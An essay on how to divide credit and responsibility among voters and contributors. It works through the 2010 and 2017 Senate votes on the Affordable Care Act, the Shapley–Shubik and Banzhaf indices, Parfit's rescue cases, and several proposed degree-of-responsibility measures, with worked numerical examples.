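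Those who wanted to name a single deciding senator could choose among several voting orders. Hot Air (2011), a conservative blog, reports that the office of Jon Tester of Montana sent out video of the roll call to prove that he had cast only the 52nd vote. Blue Hog Report (2010), an Arkansas blog, puts Tester 51st and Bernie Sanders of Vermont 60th, but it is counting the Christmas Eve roll call that passed the bill, which came after cloture and needed only a simple majority. In a Senate of 100, a 51st yes makes a simple majority certain, so by Blue Hog Report's count Tester has a better claim than Sanders to have completed the majority for final passage. That would have been a poor basis for an advertisement, and nobody seems to have run one.

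Both blogs, like Bill Nelson himself, point instead to Ben Nelson of Nebraska, the last Democrat to agree to support the bill. Four days before the cloture vote, Democrats announced that they had secured the 60th vote through a compromise. The order in which senators committed themselves has a better claim to matter than the order of the roll call, because Ben Nelson could bargain knowing that 59 others already supported the bill and that it would fail without him.

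Even so, being the last to commit explains what Ben Nelson could extract from his colleagues better than it explains why the bill passed. Other senators had bargained before committing. According to Blue Hog Report, Lincoln belonged to a group that would not agree until a public insurance option was dropped. If Nelson had settled early and Lincoln had held out until the end, she would have been the famous one, but the same 60 votes would have been necessary. Tuck's view does not favour the last senator either, because when exactly 60 votes meet a quota of 60, all of them belong to the completing set in every possible order.

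### McCain's vote in 2017

In the summer of 2017, Republicans tried to repeal the same law. They had 52 senators and, as PBS noted before the final vote, could lose only two, since Vice President Mike Pence would break a tie in their favour. *How many GOP senators voted to repeal Obamacare?* (Reynolds, 2017) records that three repeal measures failed that July. The last failed by 49 votes to 51 early on 28 July, when all 48 Democrats and independents voted no, as did three Republicans: Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and John McCain.

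If any of the 51 senators who voted no had voted yes instead, the Senate would have tied and Pence would have broken the tie to pass the bill. Each no vote was pivotal in that sense. Not voting would not have been enough, because the bill would still have failed, 49–50. Yet McCain, who walked onto the floor and turned his thumb down, got most of the credit and blame.

Suspense explains much of this. Collins and Murkowski had voted earlier that week against opening the debate, McCain had voted to open it, and nobody expected a Democrat to support repeal. For an observer who was sure of the other 99 votes and thought McCain equally likely to go either way, his vote raised the chance of defeat from 50% to 100%, while the other votes left it unchanged. These differences measure only how much the observer learned from each vote. If McCain had announced his opposition a week earlier and Murkowski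 had kept her intentions secret, the same 51 votes would have defeated the bill, but she would have received the attention.

Runciman says that to know your vote was the crucial one, you really need to switch sides at the last minute. His example is John Calcraft, a member of Parliament who spoke violently against the Reform Bill in 1831 but then voted for it. The bill passed its second reading by one vote. By contrast, when the US Supreme Court settled the 2000 election by five votes to four along party lines, it was hard to say which of the five justices had decided the outcome, although any of them could have.

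A late change of mind shows that a vote could easily have gone the other way. Halpern's milder theory grades causes by how normal the alternative would have been. On that theory, McCain's no was a better cause of the defeat than any Democrat's no, because a Republican vote for repeal would have been normal. But the same is true of Collins's and Murkowski's votes, and those two senators got far less credit.

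## Dividing one whole outcome into shares

In July 2017, 51 senators defeated the repeal bill, and every one of their votes was pivotal. If they divide the credit equally, McCain gets 1/51, the same as Collins, Murkowski or any Democrat. The shares add up to the whole result whatever the margin, so no benefit is counted twice, and none goes uncredited when the winning side has more votes than it needs. Equal shares are less obviously fair when some people have more votes than others, but game theorists have a rule that covers those cases too.

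### The completing vote in every possible order

Shapley and Shubik introduced their index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They imagined committee members voting for a bill one after another, in random order. The member who completes the majority "is given credit for having passed it" (quoted in Straffin, *The Shapley—Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities*, 1988). A voter's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the fraction of all possible orders in which that voter completes the majority.

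Suppose that shareholders A, B and C have 3, 2 and 1 votes, and that a motion needs 4. They can vote in six orders:

| Order | Running total | Completing vote |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3, 5, 6 | B |
| A, C, B | 3, 4, 6 | C |
| B, A, C | 2, 5, 6 | A |
| B, C, A | 2, 3, 6 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 4, 6 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 3, 6 | A |

A's index is 4/6, or 2/3, while B and C have 1/6 each. B has twice as many votes as C but no more power, because adding either one's votes to A's three meets the quota, and B and C together cannot meet it without A.

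The index is a special case of the *Shapley value*, which Shapley had published a year earlier as a way to divide anything that people produce together. Write v(S) for what a group S could produce by itself, and P for the people who come before person i in a particular order. Then

share of i = average over all orders of [v(P with i) − v(P)]

In a vote, v is 1 for a group that meets the quota and 0 for a group that doesn't. The bracketed term is therefore 1 for the vote that completes the quota and 0 for all the others.

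Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, which Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, state formally:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to what the whole group produces.
- **Symmetry:** two people who would add the same amount to any group get equal shares.
- **Null player:** someone who would never add anything to any group gets nothing.
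- **Linearity:** if the same people take part in two projects, each person's share of the combined product is the sum of their shares in the two.

The efficiency condition requires the shares in a vote to add up to one. The formula satisfies it because, in each order in which the votes could be counted, exactly one vote completes the winning total.

The null-player condition is also needed because giving everyone an equal share would satisfy the other three conditions but reward a shareholder whose votes could never affect any result. Shapley's original version, as given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, has only three axioms because it includes this condition in efficiency.

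### Power before the vote, credit after it

In a council of eleven with equal votes, symmetry and efficiency give each member an index of 1/11. The index describes the voting rule before anyone has voted. Suppose the council, which needs six votes to pass a motion, passes one by 8–3. One can divide the credit by applying the Shapley value to the eight supporters alone. Any six would have been enough, so they are interchangeable and each gets 1/8. The three opponents get nothing, although each also had an index of 1/11.

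Tuck's completing set gives the same figure if one averages over orders. Each of the eight supporters is among the first six in 6/8 of the orders, so if those six split the credit equally, each supporter's average share is 6/8 × 1/6, or 1/8.

With unequal votes, power and credit can differ more. If A and B support the shareholders' motion and C opposes it, it passes by 5–1. The motion needs both A and B to pass, so each gets half the credit, even though A's power index is four times B's. If C had supported it too, A's share would have risen to 2/3 and B's would have fallen to 1/6, because the motion could then have passed without B but not without A.

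Shapley and Shubik's story assumes that every member votes yes, an assumption the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa criticised in 1957. Kurz and Napel show that the index doesn't depend on it. A no vote can also settle a roll call. In the council of eleven, a sixth no makes passage impossible. If members vote in random order, each member's chance of casting the vote that settles the result equals their index under every voting rule if and only if the votes are *exchangeable*, meaning that the probability of a pattern of votes depends only on how many members vote yes, not on which ones.

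Wilmers's committee of five, which never splits 3–2, has exchangeable votes, so each member has a one in five chance of settling a random roll call, although none of them ever has a pivotal vote. Someone who shares Machover's view that these voters are not powerless might like this result, but Machover himself rejects the reasoning behind it. In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) treat the random orders as a mere representation, and point out that Shapley and Shubik called them "just a convenient conceptual device". They think that only the axioms could justify the Shapley–Shubik index, and that it measures a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that only the winners can take, rather than influence.

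Seats in a coalition cabinet are a prize of this kind. A new law usually isn't, because it affects people however they voted. The 10,000 people whom the committee saves aren't a prize either, since the members don't divide them among themselves. The members might divide the credit, but it isn't obvious that the amount of credit is fixed. Anyone who says the shares must add up to one whole needs to explain why one supporter's claim should leave less for the others.

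### The 10,000 lives, recalculated

Equal shares do remove the strange totals. If the committee of five saves 10,000 people by 3–2, each supporter gets credit for about 3,333 lives. At 4–1 each gets 2,500, and at 5–0 each gets 2,000. The total is 10,000 every time. Recruiting a fourth supporter no longer reduces everyone's credit to zero, though it does lower each of the first three supporters' credit by about 833 lives.

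It remains to compare a voter's expected share with the expected benefit of their vote. Suppose there are n voters, who are all alike as far as anyone can tell beforehand, and both sides are equally likely to win. The proposal passes half the time, so a voter's average share of the credit for passing it is 1/(2n). But a voter earns this credit only by voting yes, which each does half the time. The expected share of someone who votes yes is therefore twice as large:

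expected share = 1/(2n) ÷ 1/2 = 1/n

We can check this for five voters who toss fair coins. If one of them votes yes, the other four supply two more yes votes in 6 of 16 cases, three in 4 cases and four in 1 case. The expected share is

6/16 × 1/3 + 4/16 × 1/4 + 1/16 × 1/5 = 1/5

or 2,000 lives. The chance of being pivotal, however, is 3/8, so choosing yes instead of no saves an expected 3,750 lives. The two numbers agree if support could be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, because the chance of being pivotal is then also 1/n.

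With 1,001 voters, the gap can be enormous:

| Assumption about each voter | Expected credit for a yes voter, in lives | Expected lives saved by voting yes instead of no |
|---|---|---|
| Votes yes with probability 0.5 | 10 | 252 |
| Support unknown, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Votes yes with probability 0.6 | 17 | 0.0000003 |

In the last row, the proposal is almost certain to pass and about 601 supporters share the credit. Judged by expected credit, voting is more worthwhile in this landslide than in an even contest, which is the wrong ranking for a voter who wants to save lives.

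The agreement in the middle row depends on how the voter treats their own opinion. When support is unknown, a person who favours the proposal has some evidence that other people do too, and the figure of 1/n takes that into account. If the voter ignores this evidence and treats every possible tally of the other votes as equally likely, the expected share falls to about 0.69/n in a large electorate, while the chance of being pivotal stays at 1/n.

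The link between the index and the chance of being pivotal is more robust. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) sets out a theorem of Straffin's, which holds even when votes have unequal weights. If every voter says yes with the same unknown probability p, and all values of p are equally likely, each voter's chance of being pivotal equals their Shapley–Shubik index. Shareholder A is pivotal unless B and C both vote no, so A's chance is the average of 1 − (1 − p)² over all values of p, which is 2/3. B is pivotal when A votes yes and C votes no, so B's chance is the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/6. If each shareholder instead voted by flipping a fair coin, the three chances would be 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to more than one.

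### Parfit's two rescue missions

Parfit gave the classic argument against choosing what to do by one's share of the credit. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped in a shaft as the water rises. Four people can lift them out by standing on a platform, and four people besides you are ready to do it. You could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten people by yourself.

On what Parfit calls the "Share-of-the-Total View", you would get credit for saving 100/5 = 20 lives by joining, compared with ten by going elsewhere. But if you join, ten people you could have saved will die, even though the other four could have saved the miners without you.

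One could revise the view by subtracting from your share the amount by which you reduce the other rescuers' shares. Each of the four would be credited with 25 lives without you and 20 with you, so together they lose 20. Subtracting that from your own share of 20 leaves zero, so the revised view correctly implies that you should go elsewhere.

Parfit then changes the case so that only four people can help, including you, and rescuing the hundred needs all four. You could instead save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the joint rescue is only 25 lives, but if you leave, the hundred die and you save only fifty. To get the right answer, we must also count any increase you cause in the others' shares. Your presence raises each of the other three shares from 0 to 25, so your total becomes 25 + 75 = 100. Each of the other rescuers also gets a total of 100, so the four totals add up to 400. Parfit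 says that a view that counts this way is no longer a version of the Share-of-the-Total View.

These corrections have the same effect in the committee. At 3–2, a supporter has a share of 3,333 lives and also makes the other two supporters' shares possible, for a total of 10,000. At 4–1, a supporter has a share of 2,500 but reduces the other three supporters' shares by 833 each, for a total of zero. The corrected share is therefore the number of lives that depended on that person's vote.

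The seven coastguards face the same problem as the rescuers in Parfit's first mission, since the seventh may be tempted to join a full crew for an equal share of the 140 lives instead of saving one more person in the small boat. Brennan and Sayre-McCord describe a scheme that would fix this, in which each survivor pays a reward and all seven rescuers split the money equally, no matter who saved whom. Each rescuer then gets 141/7 rewards if someone takes the small boat and 140/7 if nobody does, so they all want someone to take it. But Brennan and Sayre-McCord doubt that esteem and moral satisfaction can be pooled like money, because these tend to go to the people who carried out the rescue.

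### Sempere and the critics

Some effective altruists nevertheless recommend using the Shapley value to decide where to give. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, describes two donors, Alice and Bob, with $1,000 each. Project P needs both donations and does 15 units of good. Projects Q and R need one donation each and do 10 units each. If both donors fund P, all 15 units depend on each of them. If one funds Q and the other funds R, only 10 units depend on each donor, even though the total is 20. Donors who want to maximise the good that depends on them may therefore prefer P, the worse plan. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 if they fund P together and 10 if they fund Q and R, so using it favours the better plan.

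Sempere also points out that Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other. The but-for test therefore gives neither any credit, while the Shapley value gives them half each. The essay includes an informal proof that if everyone maximises their own Shapley value per dollar, they will together do as much good per dollar as possible.

Critics answered by supposing that Bob has already given his $1,000 to P. Alice can complete P, for a total of 15 units, or fund Q and waste Bob's money, for a total of 10. If she compares her half share of P, 7.5 units, with the 10 units from Q, she funds Q and does less good.

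Defenders replied that this misuses the Shapley value by treating Bob's payment as if he could still withdraw it. A better calculation includes what each donor could now achieve without the other. Alice could still do 10 units of good through Q, while Bob can do nothing more. If they complete P, Alice adds 10 units when she is counted first and 15 when Bob is, an average of 12.5. If she funds Q, she adds 10 in either order. She should therefore complete P.

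The same method gives the right answers to Parfit's cases. In the mission that needs all four rescuers, you would add 50 lives by going elsewhere in any of the first three positions, and 100 by joining in the last. The average is 62.5, more than the 50 you would add by leaving. In the mission with a fifth rescuer, you would add 10 lives in each of the first three positions and 100 in the fourth. In the fifth, you would add 10 by going elsewhere but none by joining. Your average is therefore 28 if you go and 26 if you join.

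This works because the two plans differ only in what the full group achieves. Any extra life the group saves raises every share equally, so everyone prefers the plan that saves more people. The coastguards' pooled reward gives them the same incentive. The drawback is that you get credit for 28 lives after saving ten people, mostly because you were available to save the miners. That is a strange description of what you did, though it may be a sensible way to reward rescuers.

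The method also gives donors a reason to hold back in order to claim more credit. Alice's value for completing P is 7.5 if she and Bob decide together, but 12.5 if she waits until he has paid. Sempere preferred the Shapley value partly because it gave donors no such reason to wait.

Some critics would use the Shapley value only for decisions that are still open, and treat everything else as fixed. In a secret ballot, the other votes don't respond to yours, so under this compromise your credit again depends on the chance that your vote is pivotal. With large donors, however, other donors may change their plans in response. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defends the Shapley value for this kind of cooperation. Legislators who bargain over their votes seem more like these donors than like voters in a secret ballot.

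*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post that sides with Parfit, argues that you can decide whether to cooperate without assigning shares, as long as you know what the others would do. Suppose four people can either save 100 lives together or save 50 each alone. If the other three would also go their own way once you dropped out, then dropping out raises the total from 100 to 200. If they would stay whatever you did, you should join them, because that saves 100 people instead of 50.

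The post responds to the philosopher Leif Wenar, who asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a boy with a bed net when the boy's mother had to trust the aid workers and use the net. A commenter replied that Wenar was asking how to divide credit, while Parfit was explaining how to choose. This seems right. Parfit's examples show that a voter shouldn't decide whether to vote by calculating a share, but they don't show that the winners would be wrong to divide the credit equally afterwards.

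### Who counts as one contributor?

The Shapley value depends on how one groups people into contributors, even when it is used only to assign credit. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity's reminders lead 500,000 more people to use a government vaccination programme. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten separate bodies that were all needed.

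Votes raise the same problem. Suppose that three of the eight supporters in the 8–3 vote belong to a party whose members always vote together. Counted as individuals, they share 3/8 of the credit. If the party counts as a single voter with three votes, it completes the majority whenever three, four or five of the other supporters come before it, which happens in half of all orders. Its share is then 1/2, and each of the other five supporters drops from 1/8 to 1/10, although all the ballots are the same. One could reply that a party whose members can't split is in a different position, much as Halpern argued about the shareholder who had to cast all 15 votes the same way. But then the credit due to an independent councillor depends on a party's rules about discipline.

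Dividing blame is harder to accept than dividing credit, because few people think that having more accomplices makes a murderer less guilty. Sempere imagines ten people who each recreate and release a harmful piece of software, when one release is enough to do all the damage, and assigns each of them a tenth of the damage. By the same rule, each of the seven councillors bears a seventh of the blame for closing the hospital, and could have reduced it to an eighth by persuading one more colleague to vote for closure. Each of Parfit's two gunmen would be responsible for half a death, or for a tenth of one if eight more gunmen had joined them.

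## Degrees of responsibility that need not add up to one

Making each of Parfit's two gunmen responsible for only half a death seems too lenient. Giving each person a separate degree of responsibility avoids this, because several people can each score 1 for the same result. A score of 1/3 is harder to interpret. Many proposals start by counting the groups of voters that would have lost without a particular vote.

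### From a count to a share

A voter's *Banzhaf count* is the number of winning coalitions in which that voter is pivotal. It is named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, who used it in 1965 to measure voting power. Suppose again that shareholders A, B and C have 3, 2 and 1 votes and that a motion needs 4. The winning coalitions are AB, AC and ABC. A is pivotal in all of them, B only in AB and C only in AC, so their counts are 3, 1 and 1. If everyone votes by tossing a coin, each shareholder's chance of being pivotal is their count divided by four, the number of ways the other two could vote.

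Banzhaf's count describes a voting rule before anyone has voted. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, apply it to a vote that has already taken place. Under the NESS test a vote either is a cause or isn't, but it may pass the test as a member of many different groups. Braham and van Hees treat each of these groups as one contribution and add them up:

1. List every set of votes, among those cast for the winning option, that was large enough to win.
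2. For each voter, count the sets that would have fallen short without that voter.
3. Divide each voter's count by the sum of everyone's counts.

In the council of eleven, with a quota of six, suppose a proposal passes by 8–3. Only sets of exactly six supporters need every member, because a set of seven or eight could lose any one member and still meet the quota. Each supporter belongs to C(7, 5) = 21 of the sets of six. The eight counts add up to 168, so each supporter's share is 21/168, or 1/8. When votes are equal, this method always divides the result equally among the winners, as the Shapley value does, but the two can differ when votes are unequal. If all three shareholders vote yes, Braham and van Hees's shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, while the Shapley value gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

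Counting only the minimal winning sets gives strange results. Braham and van Hees imagine a committee of five in which a proposal passes if one privileged member, here called the chair, votes for it, or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote yes. The minimal winning sets are the chair alone and the four possible trios of other members. The chair belongs to one of these sets and each other member to three, so the chair's share would be 1/13 and the others' 3/13 each, even though only the chair could have passed the proposal alone. Counting larger sets as well corrects this. The chair is necessary to the eleven sets that contain the chair and at most two others. The other members' counts remain at three, so the chair's share rises to 11/23.

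### Two objections to the shares

Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility*, responded to a draft of this proposal. They provisionally accepted the NESS test and the counting of sets, but not the division that makes the shares add up to one.

Suppose three people all vote yes. By symmetry, each has a third of the total responsibility, whether the rule requires a majority or unanimity. But under unanimity any one of them could have stopped the proposal, while under majority rule none could have done so alone. Felsenthal and Machover think each voter clearly bears more responsibility under unanimity. Shares don't reflect this difference because they only compare each voter with the other two.

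They also give an example in which a voter's share moves in the wrong direction. In the standard notation, [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] means a quota of 11 and seven voters with the weights listed after the semicolon. All seven vote yes. The largest voter has a veto because the others have only ten votes in total. Any coalition that contains the two largest voters wins, with or without small voters, which gives 32 winning coalitions. The largest voter and all five small voters can also win without the voter who has five votes, for a total of 33.

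Now suppose that the largest voter buys one small voter's vote, so the weights become 7, 5, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and everyone votes yes again. There are 17 winning coalitions if we leave out the seller, who no longer has any influence.

| | Before the purchase | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Largest voter's count | 33 | 17 |
| Count of the voter with five votes | 31 | 15 |
| Each small voter's count | 1 (five voters) | 1 (four voters) |
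| Sum of the counts | 69 | 36 |
| Largest voter's share | 33/69 = 11/23 | 17/36 |

The largest voter now casts seven votes for the proposal instead of six, but its share of the responsibility has fallen slightly, from 47.8 per cent to 47.2. It already had a complete veto, which the purchase could not strengthen, but the purchase made each remaining small voter necessary to one winning coalition in 17 instead of one in 33. The same numbers could apply to firms that dump toxin in a river. If the worst polluter took over a smaller one and kept dumping both firms' waste, its share of a fixed fine would fall.

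In the published version of their paper, Braham and van Hees answer that moving weight from one voter to another changes the causal relations, so a rule about such transfers loses its intuitive force. That may justify a change in the share but hardly explains why it should fall. Their refined index for people who perform several acts at once does better. It calculates a share for each act and then adds up the shares for each person's acts. If every vote in the example counts as a separate act, the largest voter's share rises from 6/16 to 7/16.

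However, this makes each voter's share proportional to their weight, which can be just as misleading. *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, a blog post by the political theorist Arash Abizadeh, begins with a council that decides by majority, where three parties hold 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the votes. The largest party always gets its way. If all three vote yes and each tenth of the votes counts as a separate act, the two smaller parties together account for 40 per cent of the causation. This might be right if the largest party's members could have split, but Abizadeh suggests that the parties might be perfectly disciplined, in which case the smaller parties' votes never matter.

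Felsenthal and Machover accept that an authority dividing a fixed reward or fine among the voters needs shares that add up to the whole, even if some of the results look odd. They object to treating those shares as the basic measure of responsibility. Braham and van Hees partly agree. They want shares of *causation* to add up to one so that people can be compared, but they say in a note that degrees of *responsibility* need not.

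### Three scores for an 8–3 vote

The best-known separate score comes from *Responsibility and blame* (2004), by Halpern and Hana Chockler, another computer scientist. It builds on the Halpern–Pearl definition of a cause, which lets us imagine changes to the other votes. If a vote is a cause of the result, find k, the smallest number of *other* votes that would have to change before this one became pivotal. Then

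degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

In an 8–3 vote, two other supporters would have to switch, making the score 6–5, before any one supporter's vote became pivotal. So k is 2, and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/3. In a 1,001–0 vote, 500 others would have to switch, so each voter's degree is 1/501. Anyone on the losing side has a degree of zero.

Felsenthal and Machover's own score uses the same count as Braham and van Hees's share but divides it by the number of subsets of the actual yes voters that would have been large enough to win. The score is therefore the fraction of those subsets in which a given voter is pivotal. At 8–3, 28 of these subsets contain six supporters, eight contain seven and one contains all eight, for a total of 37. Each supporter is pivotal in 21 of them, so the score is 21/37. This answers the objection about unanimity, since each of three yes voters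 scores 1 if the rule requires unanimity and 1/2 if it requires a majority.

They also considered counting every winning coalition under the voting rule, including those that contain people who voted no. With equal votes, each winning councillor would score 252/1,024 whether the result was 6–5, 8–3 or 11–0, because the rule is the same each time. With unequal votes, this method could also give someone whose vote was useless a higher score than someone whose vote was essential. Felsenthal and Machover compare this to blaming a poisoning victim's death partly on a glass of harmless wine because the wine would have been deadly if the poisoner had poisoned it too.

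Abizadeh and Vetta take a different approach, in which they remove winning voters one at a time. The rules for a voter's score in a particular result are:

- A voter whose vote is pivotal scores 1.
- A voter on the losing side scores 0.
- For any other voter, imagine each way in which one member of the winning side could change sides without changing the result. The score is the average of this voter's scores in those imagined results.

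If necessary, one applies the rules again to the imagined results. In a 3–0 vote under majority rule, any one of the three voters could change sides, which gives three possible 2–1 results. Each voter is pivotal in two of them and on the losing side in the third, so each voter's score is 2/3.

At 8–3, there are eight supporters who could change sides. In one of the eight imagined results, the voter we are scoring is the one who changes, and scores 0. In the other seven, this voter is one of seven supporters in a 7–4 result. The score at 8–3 is therefore 7/8 of the score at 7–4, which by the same reasoning is 6/7 of the score at 6–5, where every supporter scores 1:

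7/8 × 6/7 × 1 = 6/8

These are the results for one vote on the winning side, with eleven voters and a quota of six:

| Measure | 6–5 | 8–3 | 11–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| NESS test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Felsenthal and Machover | 1 | 21/37 (about 0.57) | 252/1,024 (about 0.25) |
| Abizadeh and Vetta | 1 | 6/8 | 6/11 |
| Equal shares | 1/6 | 1/8 | 1/11 |

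The three separate scores match the but-for test at 6–5, when every winning vote is pivotal. As the margin grows, they decline gradually instead of dropping straight to zero, so they also match the NESS test, which counts every winning vote as a cause.

### The first six votes in a random order

Abizadeh and Vetta also describe their score as a random walk, which is easier to understand than its definition. The walk starts with the eight supporters and removes them one at a time, at random, until nobody else can leave without defeating the proposal. A voter's score is their chance of remaining at the end.

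With equal votes, the walk always stops at six supporters. If we list the six who remain in random order, followed by the person who left last and then the person who left first, every ordering of the eight is equally likely. The score is therefore the chance of being among the first six winning votes in a random order, which is 6/8. For any winning margin, it is the quota divided by the number of winning votes. This is also the chance of belonging to Tuck's completing set in a running count, so anyone who likes the score but not Tuck's theory needs a reason other than the number.

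The definition doesn't set a total, but the scores of equal voters always add up to six, whether the vote is 6–5, 8–3 or 11–0, because exactly six people remain at the end of the walk. Dividing each score by six gives the equal shares in the last row of the table. A ninth supporter would therefore lower each of the other eight scores from 6/8 to 6/9. The total of Chockler and Halpern's scores varies with the vote. It is 6 at 6–5, about 2.7 at 8–3 and about 1.8 at 11–0.

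### What the numbers measure

In a large election the scores differ much more. When J beats K by 6,000 votes to 3,999, each vote for J scores 1/1,001 by Chockler and Halpern's measure, about 2/3 by Felsenthal and Machover's, and 5/6 by Abizadeh and Vetta's. If all three measured "the voter's responsibility", it would be both negligible and nearly complete. It makes more sense to ask what each measure is useful for.

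Chockler and Halpern's number is useful in engineering as a measure of fault tolerance. If each component has a degree of 1/3, the system can survive the failure of any two. From a score of 1/3 at 8–3, the council's whip can usefully infer that the proposal would survive any two defections but not three. But the score describes the safety of the majority as much as anything a particular voter did.

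Felsenthal and Machover's score is a version of what the sociologist James Coleman called the power to prevent action. It is the probability that a supporter could have blocked the proposal, given that it passed, if every set of yes votes among the eight supporters was equally likely beforehand. But all eight voted yes, and some may never have considered doing anything else. At 11–0 the score is 252/1,024, the same as the chance of being pivotal among eleven people who vote by tossing coins. Felsenthal and Machover call their proposal tentative and regard it as a benchmark for when we know only the rule and how each person voted. If we also knew which supporters had hesitated, we would have little reason to treat every subset as equally likely.

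Abizadeh and Vetta defend their score by arguing that a measure of voting power should include partial contributions to a result, and by testing the score against *postulates*, conditions that any reasonable measure should satisfy. One is that a voter who receives part of another's vote must not lose power as a result, which the share in Felsenthal and Machover's example violates. Another is that two voters must not gain power merely because they quarrel and stop cooperating. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) adds five postulates about voters with a veto. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure fails four of them and the Shapley–Shubik index fails two, while Abizadeh and Vetta's measure satisfies all five.

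In the first version of their paper, from 2021, Abizadeh and Vetta were sceptical of attempts to single out one measure by axioms, because nobody had found a complete set in which every axiom had its own justification. Their 2024 version offers such a set for their own measure. But the postulates mostly compare voters with different amounts of influence, or the same voter under different rules, so they give little help in deciding whether one of eight equal supporters should score 1/3, 21/37 or 6/8.

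None of the scores can replace the chance of being pivotal when someone is deciding whether to vote. If 1,001 people vote on saving 10,000 lives and each is known to support the proposal with probability 0.6, voting yes instead of no saves 0.0000003 lives on average. A yes voter's expected score is about 0.01 under Chockler and Halpern's measure, 0.67 under Felsenthal and Machover's and 0.83 under Abizadeh and Vetta's. Multiplying these scores by 10,000 would give the vote a value of between about 100 and 8,300 lives.

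### Power in numbers

However, Abizadeh and Vetta also want to measure power before a vote, as well as contributions after it. They measure a voter's power as the average of that voter's scores over all possible results, weighted by how likely each result is. In the committee of five, the winners' scores always add up to three. So if the members are all alike before the vote, each has a power of 3/5, no matter how likely a close vote is.

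That includes Wilmers's committee, which never splits 3–2, so its members have some power by this measure. But the measure gives them exactly as much power as five people who toss coins, each of whom has a 3/8 chance of deciding the result. In an electorate of 100 million equal voters, each person would have a power of about 1/2. These values are reasonable for a measure of partial contribution, but they have little to do with how much one person can affect what happens.

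In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, Abizadeh concludes from the measure that people in a permanent minority have less voting power than others even if every vote has the same weight, because there is power in numbers. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, doubt that this follows. They imagine an electorate of 2,000,001 white voters, who always vote for white supremacy, and 1,000,000 black voters, who always vote against it. No single vote is ever pivotal. Each white voter scores about 0.75 for voting with the majority and would score 0 for voting against it. Each black voter scores 0 for voting against the majority and would also score about 0.75 for voting with it. If the other votes stay fixed, a white voter and a black voter therefore have practically the same power.

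To find a difference, one has to suppose that if one white voter had voted the other way, the rest would have too, because whatever changed that person's mind would have changed theirs. Philosophers call this a *backtracking* counterfactual, since it alters the past to explain the imagined change. Ingham and Kolodny argue that such reasoning gives people powers they obviously lack. Suppose Jones prays for rain on exactly those mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. By this reasoning, if Jones had prayed on a dry day, the newspaper would have forecast rain, and so it would probably have rained, even though Jones can't make it rain.

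They also show that a member of a minority can come out ahead if we hold the other votes fixed. Five people vote by simple majority. Voter 1 supports a proposal, and voters 4 and 5 are sure to oppose it, as they oppose everything voter 1 wants. Voters 2 and 3 side with voter 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise with voters 4 and 5. Voter 1 is therefore in the minority three quarters of the time. The average scores for each choice are:

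| | If this person votes yes | If this person votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 | 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 3/5 = 0.70 |
| Voter 5 | 1/4 × 3/4 ≈ 0.19 | 3/4 × 3/4 ≈ 0.56 |

Voter 1 scores higher than voter 5 whichever way they vote, because voter 1 can be pivotal and voter 5 can't. This holds as long as voters 2 and 3 side with voter 1 more than 3/23 of the time.

The rain example seems to rule out using backtracking to measure what one person can do. But the criticism applies to Abizadeh's claim about minorities and hardly affects the score for a completed vote. Ingham and Kolodny also point out that a similar example works against any measure that gives winning voters some credit and gives them less as their majority grows, which would include the other two scores in the table. The minority in their first example may well have a serious complaint about the policy, or about the power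 of the white voters as a group, but that complaint is difficult to express as a difference between one person's vote and another's.

### Is responsibility a pie?

In 1985 the philosopher Michael Zimmerman criticised the idea that each result carries a fixed amount of responsibility, so that each person's share shrinks as more people are involved. Critics now call this idea the *pie fallacy* and illustrate it with three shootings. In the first, a single assassin kills the victim. In the second, two assassins fire at once and either bullet would have been enough. In the third, it takes both bullets to kill an unusually hardy victim.

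| | Zimmerman | Chockler and Halpern | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assassin | Fully responsible | 1 | 1 |
| Two assassins, either shot enough | Each fully responsible | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Two assassins, both shots needed | Each fully responsible | 1 each | 1/2 each |

Not all critics of the pie agree with Zimmerman about the hardy victim. One could say that each assassin is only partly responsible in that case, because each shot merely contributed to the death. But the critics agree with him about the case in which either shot was enough. The second assassin does not weaken the connection between the first one's bullet and the death, so it is hard to see why the first should become less responsible. If this is right, Chockler and Halpern's measure is wrong to reduce the degree of responsibility when either shot was enough.

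The same objection applies to votes. If the vote to close the hospital passes 8–3 instead of 6–5, two more people have supported it, and Chockler and Halpern reduce each supporter's responsibility from 1 to 1/3. They defend this by appealing to a feeling that responsibility is more diffuse when there are votes to spare. But they acknowledge that it may also seem more diffuse at 100–99 than at 1–0, even though their measure gives every winning vote a responsibility of 1 in both cases. Critics infer that the feeling comes from the number of people involved, which is another instance of the pie fallacy.

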